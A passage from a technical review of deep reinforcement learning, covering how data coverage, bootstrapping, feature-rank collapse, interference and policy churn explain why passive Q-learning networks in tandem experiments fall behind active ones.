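These calculations keep the features fixed, but a deep network's features change as it trains. Suppose the two-weight function has reached the correct weights, (10, −24), and training on other states then halves the strong push's second feature. The estimate for the strong push rises from 0 to 6, and later corrections are four times slower. Moving targets have a similar effect. If the moderate push's target rises by 1 every thousand updates, the estimate for the strong push stays about 4.8 too high while the rise continues, whereas a table's entry for the strong push would not change.

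The error is therefore permanent only if a pair has no coverage, the function is too limited to fit both pairs, or the features keep changing. Otherwise it disappears, but slowly. The example doesn't refute the claim by Ostrovski and colleagues, because their networks' features change during training, but it limits what the claim can mean. Their runs lasted at most 200 iterations, so they could not distinguish a permanent error from one that was being corrected very slowly.

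### More records from the same policy

More data from the same policy mainly helps by adding state-action pairs that were missing altogether. Suppose an agent has 18 actions and makes a random move 1% of the time. If it visits a state 1,000 times, there is a 57% chance that it never tries a particular non-greedy action there. After 10,000 visits, the chance is 0.4%. But the action's share of the visits stays at 1 in 1,800, and this share determines how much its estimate improves per update. A state that the agent can reach only by making two particular random moves in a row is even rarer, at about once in 3.2 million attempts.

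In the forked experiments, copies that learned from an endless stream of the frozen agent's games got worse faster than copies that learned from its last million stored transitions, which came from many versions of its policy. Ostrovski and colleagues combined quantity with variety in a further variant called "Groundhog day". After the fork, the active agent trained for another million steps, returned to the weights it had at the fork, and repeated this until the end of the run. The passive copy thus received unlimited new data from a changing policy. It did better than the copy that learned from the frozen policy, but not clearly better than the copy with a million stored transitions. Data beyond the first million transitions therefore had no visible benefit beyond that of varying the policy.

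More data from a single policy did help in a different setting. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) tested Cal-QL, a variant of conservative Q-learning, on Hopper data from one trained policy. Its results improved significantly when the dataset grew from 200,000 to a million transitions. This is probably because a conservative method keeps its value estimates for unrecorded actions low, so its policy stays near the recorded actions, where more data from the same policy improves the estimates. The Q-learning in the tandem experiments did not keep those values low.

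### Records from other policies

Random moves are the simplest way to broaden the data. In the ordinary tandem experiment, they narrowed the gap between the active and passive agents but also made the active agent play worse, which complicates the comparison. Ostrovski and colleagues avoided this problem in the forked version by varying the random moves only after they had frozen the agent, so every copy started from an equally good policy. The copies still kept much more of their skill when the frozen agent made more random moves, whereas sticky actions had made little difference.

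They also let the passive network sample from a larger replay buffer, while the active network still used only the latest million transitions. This narrowed the gap somewhat, but mostly delayed the point at which the passive network fell far behind. Since a small environment should need a smaller buffer, they repeated the test on the simple control tasks and got much the same result.

These results look hard to reconcile with those of Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five agents on each of 60 Atari games and stored every transition, about 50 million per agent. Then they trained new agents on each agent's stored data, without any further play. The data covered the whole course of learning, from the first games to the final policy. The table shows the median scores after five times as many updates as the original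 agents had received, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and the fully trained original agent scores 100.

| Offline agent | Median score | Games in which it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with the original optimiser | 83.4 | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9 | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9 | 45 of 60 |
| Random Ensemble Mixture | 123.8 | 49 of 60 |

The last method trains 200 value estimates together. At each update it takes a randomly weighted average of them and trains that average towards the average of their targets, using the same weights. None of the four methods penalises unfamiliar actions or keeps the policy near the recorded ones.

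Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the dataset's size, about 50 times that of their buffer. Variety is probably at least as important. QR-DQN and the random mixture played about as well as the original in most of the games tested when trained on a random tenth of the transitions, drawn from the same mix of policies. Agarwal and colleagues also trained on the first 20 million frames of each record, about 5 million transitions from agents that still played poorly. On most games, the offline agents beat the best policy in these data. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues recorded twice as many transitions from a single partly trained agent, and standard methods trained on those did worse than that agent. The comparison is loose because the two studies also differ in other settings.

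The choice of algorithm matters too. Fujimoto and colleagues had seen DDPG fail in the *final buffer* test. Agarwal and colleagues repeated a version of that test on three simulated robots, and offline DDPG again did poorly. TD3, a later method that uses the lower of two Q-networks' estimates in its targets, did much better than the agent that had collected the data, and about as well as BCQ. So when one algorithm fails on a dataset, the dataset may still contain enough information to learn a good policy.

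Data from deliberate exploration can remove the need for special offline methods in some tasks. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes ExORL, a project in which agents first explored without any reward and researchers then labelled the records with the rewards for a particular task. Ordinary off-policy methods trained on these data outperformed methods designed for offline learning.

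Broad data can still fall short on long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated datasets of up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size, for each of four simulated robot tasks. These included rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data, and checked that data collected with the same scripts was enough to solve easier versions with fewer objects.

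None of the four offline methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight-cube task. Scores often levelled off well below the maximum as the data grew from a million transitions to a billion. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, improved some scores but did not solve the tasks.

Park and colleagues attribute the plateau to bootstrapping over many steps. They tested this on a "combination lock", a row of states with two actions each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one returns it to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal. The datasets covered all actions evenly, so missing data could not explain a failure. As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, ordinary Q-learning made large errors in its value estimates and deteriorated faster than a version that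 added up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping.

Even a very small error can also do harm in the lock. With 4,096 states, the correct value at the start is −4,095, and the wrong action there is worth only 1 less because it wastes a single step. Estimates within 0.1% of the correct values can therefore rank the two actions wrongly. If every bootstrapped update added a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, the total bias would be about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets. Over-generalisation may contribute to this bias, but the experiments don't separate it from other sources.

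### The learner's own data

In the tandem experiments, adding data from the passive network's own play helped most. Ostrovski and colleagues let both networks play and keep their own buffers. The active network trained only on its own games, while the passive one trained on a mixture of the two buffers. When 10 to 20% of the mixture came from the passive network's own play, its disadvantage was already much smaller, and with equal parts the gap disappeared.

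A small share of data from an agent's own play can have a large effect because the agent records the actions it over-estimates. If the passive robot wrongly prefers the strong push, it uses that push at nearly every opportunity. If 10% of its training data comes from its own play, the strong push's share rises from 1% to about 11%. By the same calculation as before, the greedy choice becomes correct after about 70 updates instead of 730. The agent also visits the states its mistakes lead to, which another agent's random moves may never reach.

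In the tandem experiment of Lin and colleagues, the passive network played 10% of the episodes and still did much worse than the active one. This is compatible with the result of Ostrovski and colleagues, where a 10% mixture reduced the gap between the networks without closing it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues trained their world-model agents on several kinds of data. Besides the tandem agent, they trained a *passive* agent that could sample from the active agent's complete record from the start. The passive agent often learned faster at first, because the record included good play that the active agent had achieved only late in training. On several tasks, however, it later became erratic or got worse.

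In a maze task, researchers counted how often the training data included the places that each trained agent passed through. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. All three had learned from the same data, but the two offline agents ended up in parts of the maze that the data barely covered.

Chen and colleagues trained passive agents on only the second half of the active agent's record, which contained mostly successful episodes. These agents did worse than agents trained on a random half of the whole record, since successful episodes tend to follow the same few routes. In the maze, agents trained on the first half of the record did better than those trained on the random half in the later stages of training, because the active agent had solved the maze early and the second half added little variety.

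A further experiment used data from an agent that sought out states where several models disagreed about what would happen next. Passive agents trained on these data generally outperformed the agent that had learned the task while exploring, and tandem agents did about as well as that agent in most tasks. But on two of the harder tasks (making a four-legged robot run, and picking up and placing an object), results were much worse with these data than with data from an agent pursuing the task. Many of the exploratory records had nothing to do with the task. On the running task, weighting the task reward and the exploration bonus equally gave better results than using the task reward alone. The best weighting differed between tasks.

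Chen and colleagues let passive agents add their own data at regular intervals. With 10%, the agents generally recovered the active agent's performance. With only 1%, some runs fluctuated widely, and a few did worse than with no new data. They attributed the fluctuations to performance rising when new data arrived and then falling as the model overfitted to a nearly fixed dataset.

They also tried adding data only when the agent seemed to need it. Every 5,000 steps, they divided the world model's error in four test episodes by its error on the stored data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. This matched the 10% schedule with an average of 5.67% new data. The amount ranged from none in two tasks to 20% in a task where a two-jointed arm has to touch a small target. These percentages exclude the test episodes, which also require the environment.

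### More updates on the same records

Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network in a tandem pair several updates for each update of the active one, and its play got worse. The extra updates should have helped if the network had simply not finished learning. In the two-push example, more updates at a fixed share of the data always bring the estimate closer to the truth, apart from the error that a limited function cannot remove. The Atari result therefore needs another explanation, such as changing features or targets.

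Extra updates can also do harm when the data is much broader. Agarwal and colleagues found that their offline agents started to deteriorate after a certain number of updates, which they compare to overfitting. They used test games to decide when to stop and reported their agents' best scores. Their results therefore show that broad data can produce a good policy, but not that the policy will stay good if training continues indefinitely. In Chen and colleagues' work on world models, the passive agent's score also fell in the second half of training on two robot-arm tasks, as its prediction error on its own test episodes rose.

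In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) traced this kind of decline to the features in the last hidden layer. They measured the features' *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. They put the features of many state-action pairs in a matrix, whose singular values measure the variation in each direction, and counted how many of the largest singular values were needed to reach 99% of the sum of them all. If the singular values are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.05, the first two make up 99.01% of the sum, so the effective rank is 2.

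In the robot example, if the rank falls from 2 to 1, the features of the two pushes lie along a single line. The function then effectively has one weight and can no longer give both pushes their true values. A network that starts with enough capacity could lose it during training in this way.

In offline training on Atari, only 20 to 100 of the 512 feature directions remained active, and performance generally declined as this number, the rank, fell. The rank also collapsed with a dataset four times as large and much more varied, so a lack of data was not the whole cause. Agents that collected their own data had the same problem if they made many updates per step of play. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns, the rank did not collapse, but starting each round of fitting with a fresh network did not prevent the collapse. They conclude that bootstrapping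 is central to the problem.

*DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) refined this finding by tracking the inner product between the features of a recorded state-action pair and those of the next pair, whose value is used in the first pair's training target. On two Atari games, this product kept rising during Q-learning even after the average value estimate had settled. It stayed low when the targets were observed returns, and also with SARSA, which bootstraps only from recorded actions. It did rise when the targets used actions drawn from a model of the behaviour policy, which are plausible but need not appear in the data. The rise therefore depended mainly on bootstrapping from actions missing from the data.

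This connects to self-excitation, where errors grow when training on one state-action pair also moves the next pair's value. For a network that takes the action as an input, the inner product of the two pairs' features is the last layer's contribution to the kernel between them. As this product rises, an update to one pair changes its own target more. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the product to existing offline methods and report about 60% better performance on the harder D4RL tasks. They also found that long training can degrade performance without any over-estimation. This is relevant to the tandem results, where removing the inflated values hardly improved play.

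### Three phases of training, and the limits of feature rank

Gulcehre and colleagues examined the rank explanation on a larger scale in 2022, mainly with offline Q-learning on recorded Atari play. They describe three phases of training. In the first, the rank drops sharply within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, and the agent learns simple behaviour that scores poorly. In the second, the rank rises and levels off while the agent learns to play well. In the third, the rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score usually falls too.

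The agent passed through all three phases on Ms. Pac-Man but never left the first on Ice Hockey, because the agent that had generated the data played badly and most of the record was random exploration. Data with many random moves is therefore not enough if those moves rarely lead to good play. The third phase appeared only in offline learning with bootstrapping, and the right settings could avoid it. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from targets that use the values of unseen actions.

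Much of the late collapse came from *dead units*. The networks used ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every input to the network. Its weights receive no gradient, so more training can revive it only if earlier layers change its input. If 500 of 512 units are dead, the rank cannot exceed 12. Higher learning rates and smaller training batches produced more dead units. Few units were dead in the first phase, so the low rank in that phase had another cause.

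Networks trained only to imitate the recorded actions, without learning values, also developed dead units and lost rank when the learning rate was high enough, although networks trained with bootstrapping collapsed severely at lower rates. This weakens the argument that bootstrapping alone explains the fall in rank.

The link between rank and performance also depended on the type of network. Gulcehre and colleagues trained networks with many different settings on the game Gravitar and compared those above the median rank with those below it. Among ReLU networks, the high-rank group's normalised score was 1.15 higher. Among networks with tanh units, whose output varies smoothly between −1 and 1, the difference was only 0.19. On Asterix, the differences were 0.09 for ReLU networks and 0.01 for tanh networks. Across a wide range of settings and models, the correlation disappeared, and some networks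 with collapsed features played as well as the best.

Raising the feature rank directly did not reliably help either. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised it by about 67 on average without a matching gain in score. Adding a strong loss on the features prevented the rank from collapsing but made the agents play worse. Networks trained to imitate the data kept a much higher rank than Q-learning networks but scored lower. A few feature directions may be enough for a game, and the rank does not measure whether the network has kept the useful ones.

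In the tandem experiment, the passive network ended with a lower rank than the active one, although both had reused the same data equally often. But Gulcehre and colleagues did not think the difference in rank could explain how much worse the passive network scored. In the forked version, the rank of the copies trained by Q-learning stayed level while their play collapsed. Long training can therefore do damage through feature collapse, but a network's play can also deteriorate without it.

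## Whether training makes networks interfere too much or too little

Feature collapse does not explain all of the passive networks' failures, which leaves over-generalisation as the main suspected cause. Ostrovski and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Bengio and colleagues for the idea that narrow data can cause over-generalisation, but that paper's main finding is about the opposite problem. Bengio and colleagues found that *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods with bootstrapped targets that includes Q-learning and SARSA, easily produces networks in which an update at one state barely affects other states. They call such networks under-generalising. If this holds everywhere, a network trained by Q-learning behaves rather like a lookup table, and its errors on rare actions need another explanation.

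### Classifiers and Q-learning agents on the same images

Bengio and colleagues compared image classifiers with Q-learning agents on the same pictures, taken from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The agent starts each episode seeing only an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of an image. At each step it can move the window 8 pixels in one of four directions, which uncovers more of the image, or name one of ten classes. The episode ends when it names the right class or after 20 steps. Because each episode uses one image, the researchers could test the agents on unseen images, as they would a classifier.

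They trained networks of several widths and depths on between 20 and 50,000 images and measured the *generalisation gap*, which is the difference in performance between the training images and new ones. They also measured interference as the inner product of the gradients of the network's highest output at two inputs. That output is the confidence in the chosen class for a classifier and the value of the greedy action for an agent.

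Among the classifiers, networks with more interference had larger gaps, with a correlation above 0.9 across all runs. Among the Q-learning agents, once there were enough training images, those with less interference had larger gaps, and the correlation was strongly negative at each dataset size. Low interference was therefore a sign that an agent had memorised its training images. Larger networks had less interference than smaller ones when they learned values, but more when they learned to classify.

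Bootstrapping may not fully explain this contrast. When the researchers pooled all dataset sizes, the negative correlation for the agents was too weak to show a clear trend. Two ordinary regression tasks, one using robot arm data and one using California house prices, gave much the same result. Learning values is also a form of regression, so part of the contrast may come from predicting numbers instead of classes.

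### What bootstrapping does to neighbouring states

The Atari experiments in the same paper isolate the effect of bootstrapping better, because all the networks predict the same kind of number. Bengio and colleagues recorded games played by a well-trained agent and trained new networks on the recordings. Some networks had fixed targets, such as the observed returns or the trained agent's own value estimates. Others used ordinary Q-learning, with targets from their own estimates. After updating a network at one state, they measured how much the Q-learning loss fell at states up to 30 steps earlier or later in the same game.

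With fixed targets, an update also reduced the loss at neighbouring states, especially those within ten steps. With Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. With RMSProp, an update improved the estimate at its own state but made those at neighbouring states slightly worse. However, the choice of optimiser hardly affected the tandem gap.

Agents that learned by playing benefited more from each update than networks that learned by Q-learning from the expert's recorded play. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an agent's early random play gives its network little variety to represent, so the network learns a few simple features and must later fit new states into them. They ruled out the playing agents' longer training as the cause because the difference was already there after 500,000 steps.

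One proposed explanation for the small benefit is that neighbouring states often have errors of opposite sign. Suppose six consecutive states have no rewards between them, the discount factor is 1, and the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each state's target is the next state's estimate, so every error is +1. An update that raises one estimate, and its neighbours with it, moves them all in the right direction. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are the same size but alternate between +1 and −1, and the same update moves half of the neighbours further from their targets.

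In Ms. Pac-Man, Bengio and colleagues measured how much the sign of the error varied within windows of five consecutive states. Networks with both strong interference and highly variable signs played much worse than the others. A much smaller learning rate reduced the problem but required many more updates. They also derived how an update changes interference, and found that it tends to fall between similar inputs whose errors have opposite signs. With fixed targets, such disagreements may fade as the network fits the data. Bootstrapped targets keep moving, so new disagreements keep appearing. This would explain why Q-learning ends with weak interference. However, strong interference and variable signs also occurred together (correlation 0.71), and the data do not show which causes the other.

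TD(λ) can vary the amount of bootstrapping gradually. Its target is a weighted average of targets that add up one or more observed rewards before they bootstrap. The target with $n$ rewards has the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. At λ = 0 this is the usual one-step target, at λ = 0.9 the average number of rewards is ten, and as λ approaches 1 the target approaches the observed return. In Ms. Pac-Man, gradients at neighbouring states were more similar at higher λ, and an update at one state reduced the loss at its neighbours more. Because only the amount of bootstrapping changed, this is the paper's best evidence that bootstrapping weakens interference.

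### Why value learning might favour memorising

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which starts from the fact that bootstrapping corrects some errors more slowly than others. Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, with γ = 0.99. If the value estimates for both states are 10 too high, each state's target is 9.9 too high, and the temporal-difference error is only 0.1. If one estimate is 10 too high and the other 10 too low, the first state's target is 9.9 too low, and the temporal-difference error is 19.9. A tabular learner therefore corrects the second kind of mistake 199 times as fast as the first. Training on observed returns would correct both at the same speed.

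An error pattern across states shrinks at a rate proportional to $1-\gamma\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue under the transition matrix. Patterns that change little from one state to the next have eigenvalues near 1 and shrink slowly, while those that flip sign at every step have eigenvalues near −1 and shrink quickly. So early in training, bootstrapping makes a network fit the jagged parts of the value function before the smooth ones. Lyle and colleagues argue that this teaches the network to treat similar states separately, and that finite gradient steps add to the effect by penalising large gradients while the errors are still erratic.

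To test this, they took a set of transitions and made one update at each of them in turn, always from the same weights θ. They recorded the changes in a matrix:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_j}(x_i) - V_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the weights after an update on transition $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the resulting change in the estimated value of state $x_i$. The matrix has full rank for a lookup table, where only the diagonal entries are nonzero, and rank 1 for a function with a single weight. The rank, ignoring negligible directions, therefore indicates how independently the network updates the values of different states.

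In Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank started low and rose over the first five million frames, until the matrices resembled those of a lookup table. It stayed low in agents that received no reward, as the theory predicts, because their targets have no jagged part to fit. Lyle and colleagues also tested agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, using methods that train a policy directly, alongside a value network. A value network that shared no weights with the policy had the highest rank early in training, and the policy networks had the lowest.

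A network's training history seems to matter as well as its design. When Lyle and colleagues trained a fresh network to reproduce a finished one, the new network was more consistent when they added noise to its inputs. In five ProcGen games, a fresh copy of a trained policy also did significantly better than the original on levels it had not seen. Unlike the originals, the fresh networks never had to fit the erratic early targets. Weak interference may make training more stable, but Lyle and colleagues think this comes with a loss of generalisation.

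### Which inputs the measurements compare

These results don't contradict the over-generalisation account, because they concern different inputs. Bengio and colleagues compared the highest outputs at two different states, or the losses on recorded transitions. Lyle and colleagues measured changes in the values of states that agents had visited. Ostrovski and colleagues are concerned with actions that are rare in the data, often in states that appear many times. In terms of the kernel, the first two groups measured entries between recorded inputs, while over-generalisation depends on the entries between recorded and unrecorded inputs.

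Low interference between the state-action pairs in the data does not imply low interference between those pairs and ones outside the data. Suppose a linear value function gives three state-action pairs the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the data contain only the first two, with true values of 10 and 5. The gradients of the recorded pairs are at right angles, so an update at one leaves the other's estimate unchanged, as in a table. The third pair is another action in the first pair's state, and its true value is 0. Training from zero brings the weights to (10, 5), so the estimate for the third pair is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. The greedy policy therefore chooses it over the first pair's action, which has an estimate of 10.

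Even weak coupling can raise an unrecorded pair's estimate far above the recorded values if there are enough recorded pairs. Suppose 100 recorded pairs, each with a value of 10, do not interfere with one another, and one unrecorded pair has a kernel entry of only 0.1 with each of them. If all the estimates start at zero, fitting the recorded pairs raises the estimate for the unrecorded pair to 100 × 0.1 × 10 = 100. Checking the entries one at a time would miss this problem because each entry is small.

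In the theory of Lyle and colleagues, when training covers only some states, the estimates for the others change according to the kernel between trained and untrained states, multiplied by the errors on the trained ones. They also trained networks on a rapidly varying function and then on a real value function, and found that the networks could fit the training states while being badly wrong on states in between. Unlike a table, a network that memorises its data has no fixed default for states it has never been trained on.

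The two ideas can therefore both be true, because a network can treat recorded states almost separately and still give wrong values to unrecorded actions. Ostrovski and colleagues' citation of the 2020 paper remains awkward, though, because that paper provides a way to measure interference but no evidence that narrow data make it excessive.

Kumar and colleagues found that the inner products between the features of consecutive state-action pairs grew during training. This need not contradict Bengio and colleagues' results, because the growth depended mainly on targets that used actions missing from the data. An inner product also grows when the features merely become longer, whereas the cosine similarity in the TD(λ) experiment ignores length. The study is therefore further evidence that coupling to unrecorded actions can grow during training, but it does not show that recorded pairs interfere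 more.

### How much the estimates change by accident

Even weak interference can have large effects on behaviour, because a small change in the value estimates can change which action has the highest estimate. This helps to explain why Schaul and colleagues found that a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. They call this *policy churn*, and measured it by comparing a network's greedy actions on states from the replay buffer with those of a copy one update older.

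Over the roughly ten million updates of a full training run, a game-playing agent with a neural value function changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state. Tabular planning methods change it about once per state in small tasks before they finish, and a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changes its answer about ten times per image. Most of the agent's changes were between actions with different effects, so duplicate actions do not explain how often it switches. Giving agents all 18 actions in every game, including many duplicates, hardly altered the rate.

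Churn can help an agent that collects its own data. Schaul and colleagues found that many Atari agents learned well with ε = 0, when constant changes in the greedy policy were the only source of variety in their moves. Their scores often collapsed when, still with ε = 0, they chose moves with the target network, which changes much less often. A passive network has the same churn but gains no new data from it.

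*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) relates churn to the kernel. Value churn is interference at inputs that the update was not meant to change, so its size is approximately the step size times the kernel entry times the error at the updated pair. The same formula applies to a policy network if we use the policy's own kernel and replace the error with the slope of the Q-function at the chosen action.

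Tang and Berseth describe a feedback chain in methods that train both a Q-network and a policy network. Churn in the Q-network changes the slope that the policy follows, so the policy trains in a slightly wrong direction. Churn in the policy changes the actions whose values enter the targets, so the Q-network trains towards slightly wrong values. The next updates start from these errors and produce more churn, so the errors can accumulate and amplify each other. Unlike self-excitation, in which errors grow because an update raises its own target, this process does not require the changes to have a consistent direction.

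To reduce churn, they draw a second random batch $B$ from the stored data at each step and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{y\in B}\big(Q_{\theta_t}(y) - Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(y)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ are the weights from one update earlier. Ideally the penalty would compare the current weights with the next ones, but those have not been computed yet. On MinAtar, the penalty reduced churn in values and changes in greedy actions, and agents learned faster and scored higher.

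The effects were larger for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. That limit applies only to states in the current batch, so churn can change the policy by more than the limit in other states. With networks four times as wide as usual and ten million steps of training, a similar penalty on the policy raised the return from about 3,010 to 4,920 for a simulated four-legged robot, and from about 3,000 to 4,830 for a humanoid.

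The gains were less certain in offline learning. Tang and Berseth added the value penalty to implicit Q-learning, whose targets use only recorded actions. Scores rose on five of six maze datasets, with the largest increase from 54 to 72, and fell from 74 to 67 on the sixth. Several of these differences were no larger than the standard errors, which ranged from about 2 to 12 points. The feedback chain cannot explain the gains, because the policy does not affect the targets in this method.

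The penalty also does little to constrain value estimates for rare actions. Both of its batches come from the same stored data, so it holds the values of recorded state-action pairs steady and constrains those of unrecorded pairs only indirectly. It may suppress useful changes along with harmful ones.

Accidental changes to value estimates can do lasting harm even when an agent collects its own data. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) gives an example from Four Rooms, a small grid world divided by walls. PPO changed its policy from the start, using early value estimates with large errors. Around iteration 80, the agent lost skills it had already learned. Its value network over-estimated areas the agent rarely visited, including the bottom room, and its policy got worse there. The policy then avoided those areas, so the agent never gathered the data needed to correct the estimates.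 An alternative method, which kept the policy fixed until the value estimates had settled, kept visiting the valuable states and reached the optimal policy.

### Lowering interference

If interference does harm, reducing it should improve learning. In *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020) reduced it by changing the network's inputs. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the network receives its position and velocity. States with similar positions and velocities can have very different values, for example when one car has just enough speed to reach the top and another does not. A unit in the first hidden layer responds to half of the input space, so training on one state affects many others.

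Ghiassian and colleagues replaced the two numbers, position and velocity, with many inputs that are each either 0 or 1. In the simpler version, they divided each number's values into 20 ranges and switched on the input for the range containing the current value. Two states with velocities in the same range but positions in different ranges then share one of their two active inputs, and states that differ in both ranges share none. The other version, *tile coding*, lays eight overlapping grids of 4 by 4 squares over the state space and switches on one square in each grid.

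They tested both versions on Mountain Car and on Acrobot, a jointed pendulum that must swing its feet above a bar, with five training set-ups and 30 runs of each. With the new inputs, the networks usually learned faster, reached equal or better final performance, and were less sensitive to the step size. They could measure interference only for a fixed policy in Mountain Car, where the cosine similarity of gradients at pairs of visited states was lower with the new inputs. But the new inputs describe only the state, so the experiment shows that less interference between states can help, but not how the actions affect one another.

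In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured harmful interference by computing the average change in squared error over a sample of stored transitions after each update. They counted the change as interference only if the error had risen. They averaged the interference within each stage of training, during which the agent's policy stayed fixed, and then looked at the worst tenth of the stages, because a few bad stages can ruin an agent's performance.

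One study compared a measure of interference with how far an agent's score fell below its earlier best. It used 360 agents with a target network and 360 without, in Acrobot and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Among the agents with a target network, those with more interference lost significantly more of their earlier performance. Agents without one had more interference and were often too unstable to learn anything that an update could damage. More interference also went with larger losses when agents that had learned offline continued to train by playing.

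Liu and colleagues then trained networks to avoid harmful interference. Their learner makes several trial updates on different batches, then moves its weights part of the way towards the result. This favours weights that can be updated further with little damage. In both tasks without target networks, the method reduced interference and the loss of performance, and improved scores. Much larger batches worked much less well and in two cases increased interference. An objective that directly aligned the gradients of different transitions also worked less well.

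The studies disagree about whether larger networks interfere more.

| Study | Networks | What the study measured | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Several widths and depths, image task | Inner product of gradients | Falls |
| Ghiassian and colleagues | 5 to 75 hidden units, Mountain Car | Cosine similarity of gradients | Generally falls |
| Liu and colleagues | 64 to 512 units per layer, Cartpole and Acrobot | Rise in loss on stored transitions | Rises |
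| Tang and Berseth | Up to 16 times the usual size, robot tasks with PPO | Change in the policy per update | Rises |

The gradient-based measures fall as networks grow, while those based on the effects of an update rise. This may be because a larger network's outputs move further per update at the same learning rate. Consistent with this, Tang and Berseth found that lowering the learning rate as networks grew recovered part of the lost performance. The tasks and sizes also differ, so we can't tell from the table how width affects the gap between active and passive networks.

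### Interference between actions in the same state

Ostrovski and colleagues suggested measuring gradient interference directly but left it to future work. The nearest published measurement is in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which started from a puzzling result in offline training on D4RL. A policy trained only to maximise the learned Q-function scored 53, 92 and 91 on three simulated robots when the data came from the replay buffer of an agent trained only to a medium level of skill, but −4, 2 and 0 when it came from expert policies. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100.

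Kim and colleagues built a small, exactly solvable problem. A car's position is between −5 and 5, and an action $a$ between −1 and 1 moves it by $2a$. Reaching position 0 gives a reward of 100, and each action has a penalty of $30a^2$. They computed the true action values and made two datasets. Every action was within 0.05 of the best one for its state in the expert set, and within 0.5 in the medium set. They then trained networks by plain regression on the true values of the recorded state-action pairs, without bootstrapping.

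The network learned the true Q-function well from the medium data, but its estimates from the expert data were nearly flat across actions in each state, so poor actions seemed about as good as the expert's. The expert data contain little information about how value depends on the action, and the network extended the almost constant values to the whole range. The regression targets were exact, so bootstrapping cannot be the cause in this problem. A table would have left the unrecorded actions at their initial values, so the error comes from how the network generalises from narrow data. Training with implicit Q-learning gave a similar result.

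Kim and colleagues then measured the kernel in two harder tasks, Hopper and a cart that balances two linked poles, after training with implicit Q-learning. In a fixed state, they computed how strongly an update at one reference action would move the estimate for every other action, relative to its effect on the reference action itself. After training on expert data, this ratio was uniformly high, so an update on one action would move all the others by almost as much. After training on medium data, the ratio was high near the reference action and fell with distance. The over-generalisation account predicts the uniformly high ratio seen with expert data, and the broader medium data reduced it.

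A network that largely ignores the action can still have weak interference between states. An update on one action moves the estimates for every action in that state, but it may have little effect on other states. Kim and colleagues did not measure interference between states, so no experiment has yet shown both patterns in one network. Their kernel results also describe networks at the end of training, with the reference action fixed at zero, so they cannot show how the coupling between actions developed.

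In the D4RL runs in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, the kernel settled into a stable pattern, apart from its overall size. If that pattern strongly links the values of recorded actions to those of unrecorded ones, more training on the same data is unlikely to undo the link.

No published work yet appears to measure how the gradients for common and rare actions relate in Atari tandem pairs. Schaul and colleagues came closest, counting changes in the greedy action while a forked copy trained on a frozen agent's data. Such counts show that the estimates for different actions move relative to one another, but not how much of that movement occurs because updates on common actions also change the estimates for rare ones. The results from robot control may not apply to Atari either, because Atari networks couple different actions only through their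 shared layers.

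## How predictions behave far from the data, and what architecture changes

Training on recorded actions can change a network's estimates for unrecorded ones, and the shape of the resulting errors tends to depend on the network's design. Some networks extend their estimates in a straight line beyond the data, while others settle near the average of their training targets. Changing the design can replace one shape with the other, so researchers can use such changes to test how much of the failure comes from the network.

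### Straight lines beyond the data

Many Q-networks use ReLU units. If such a network has one input and one hidden layer, its graph consists of straight pieces, with a joint wherever a unit switches on or off. Training places the joints where the data bend. Beyond the last joint, the graph continues indefinitely as a straight line.

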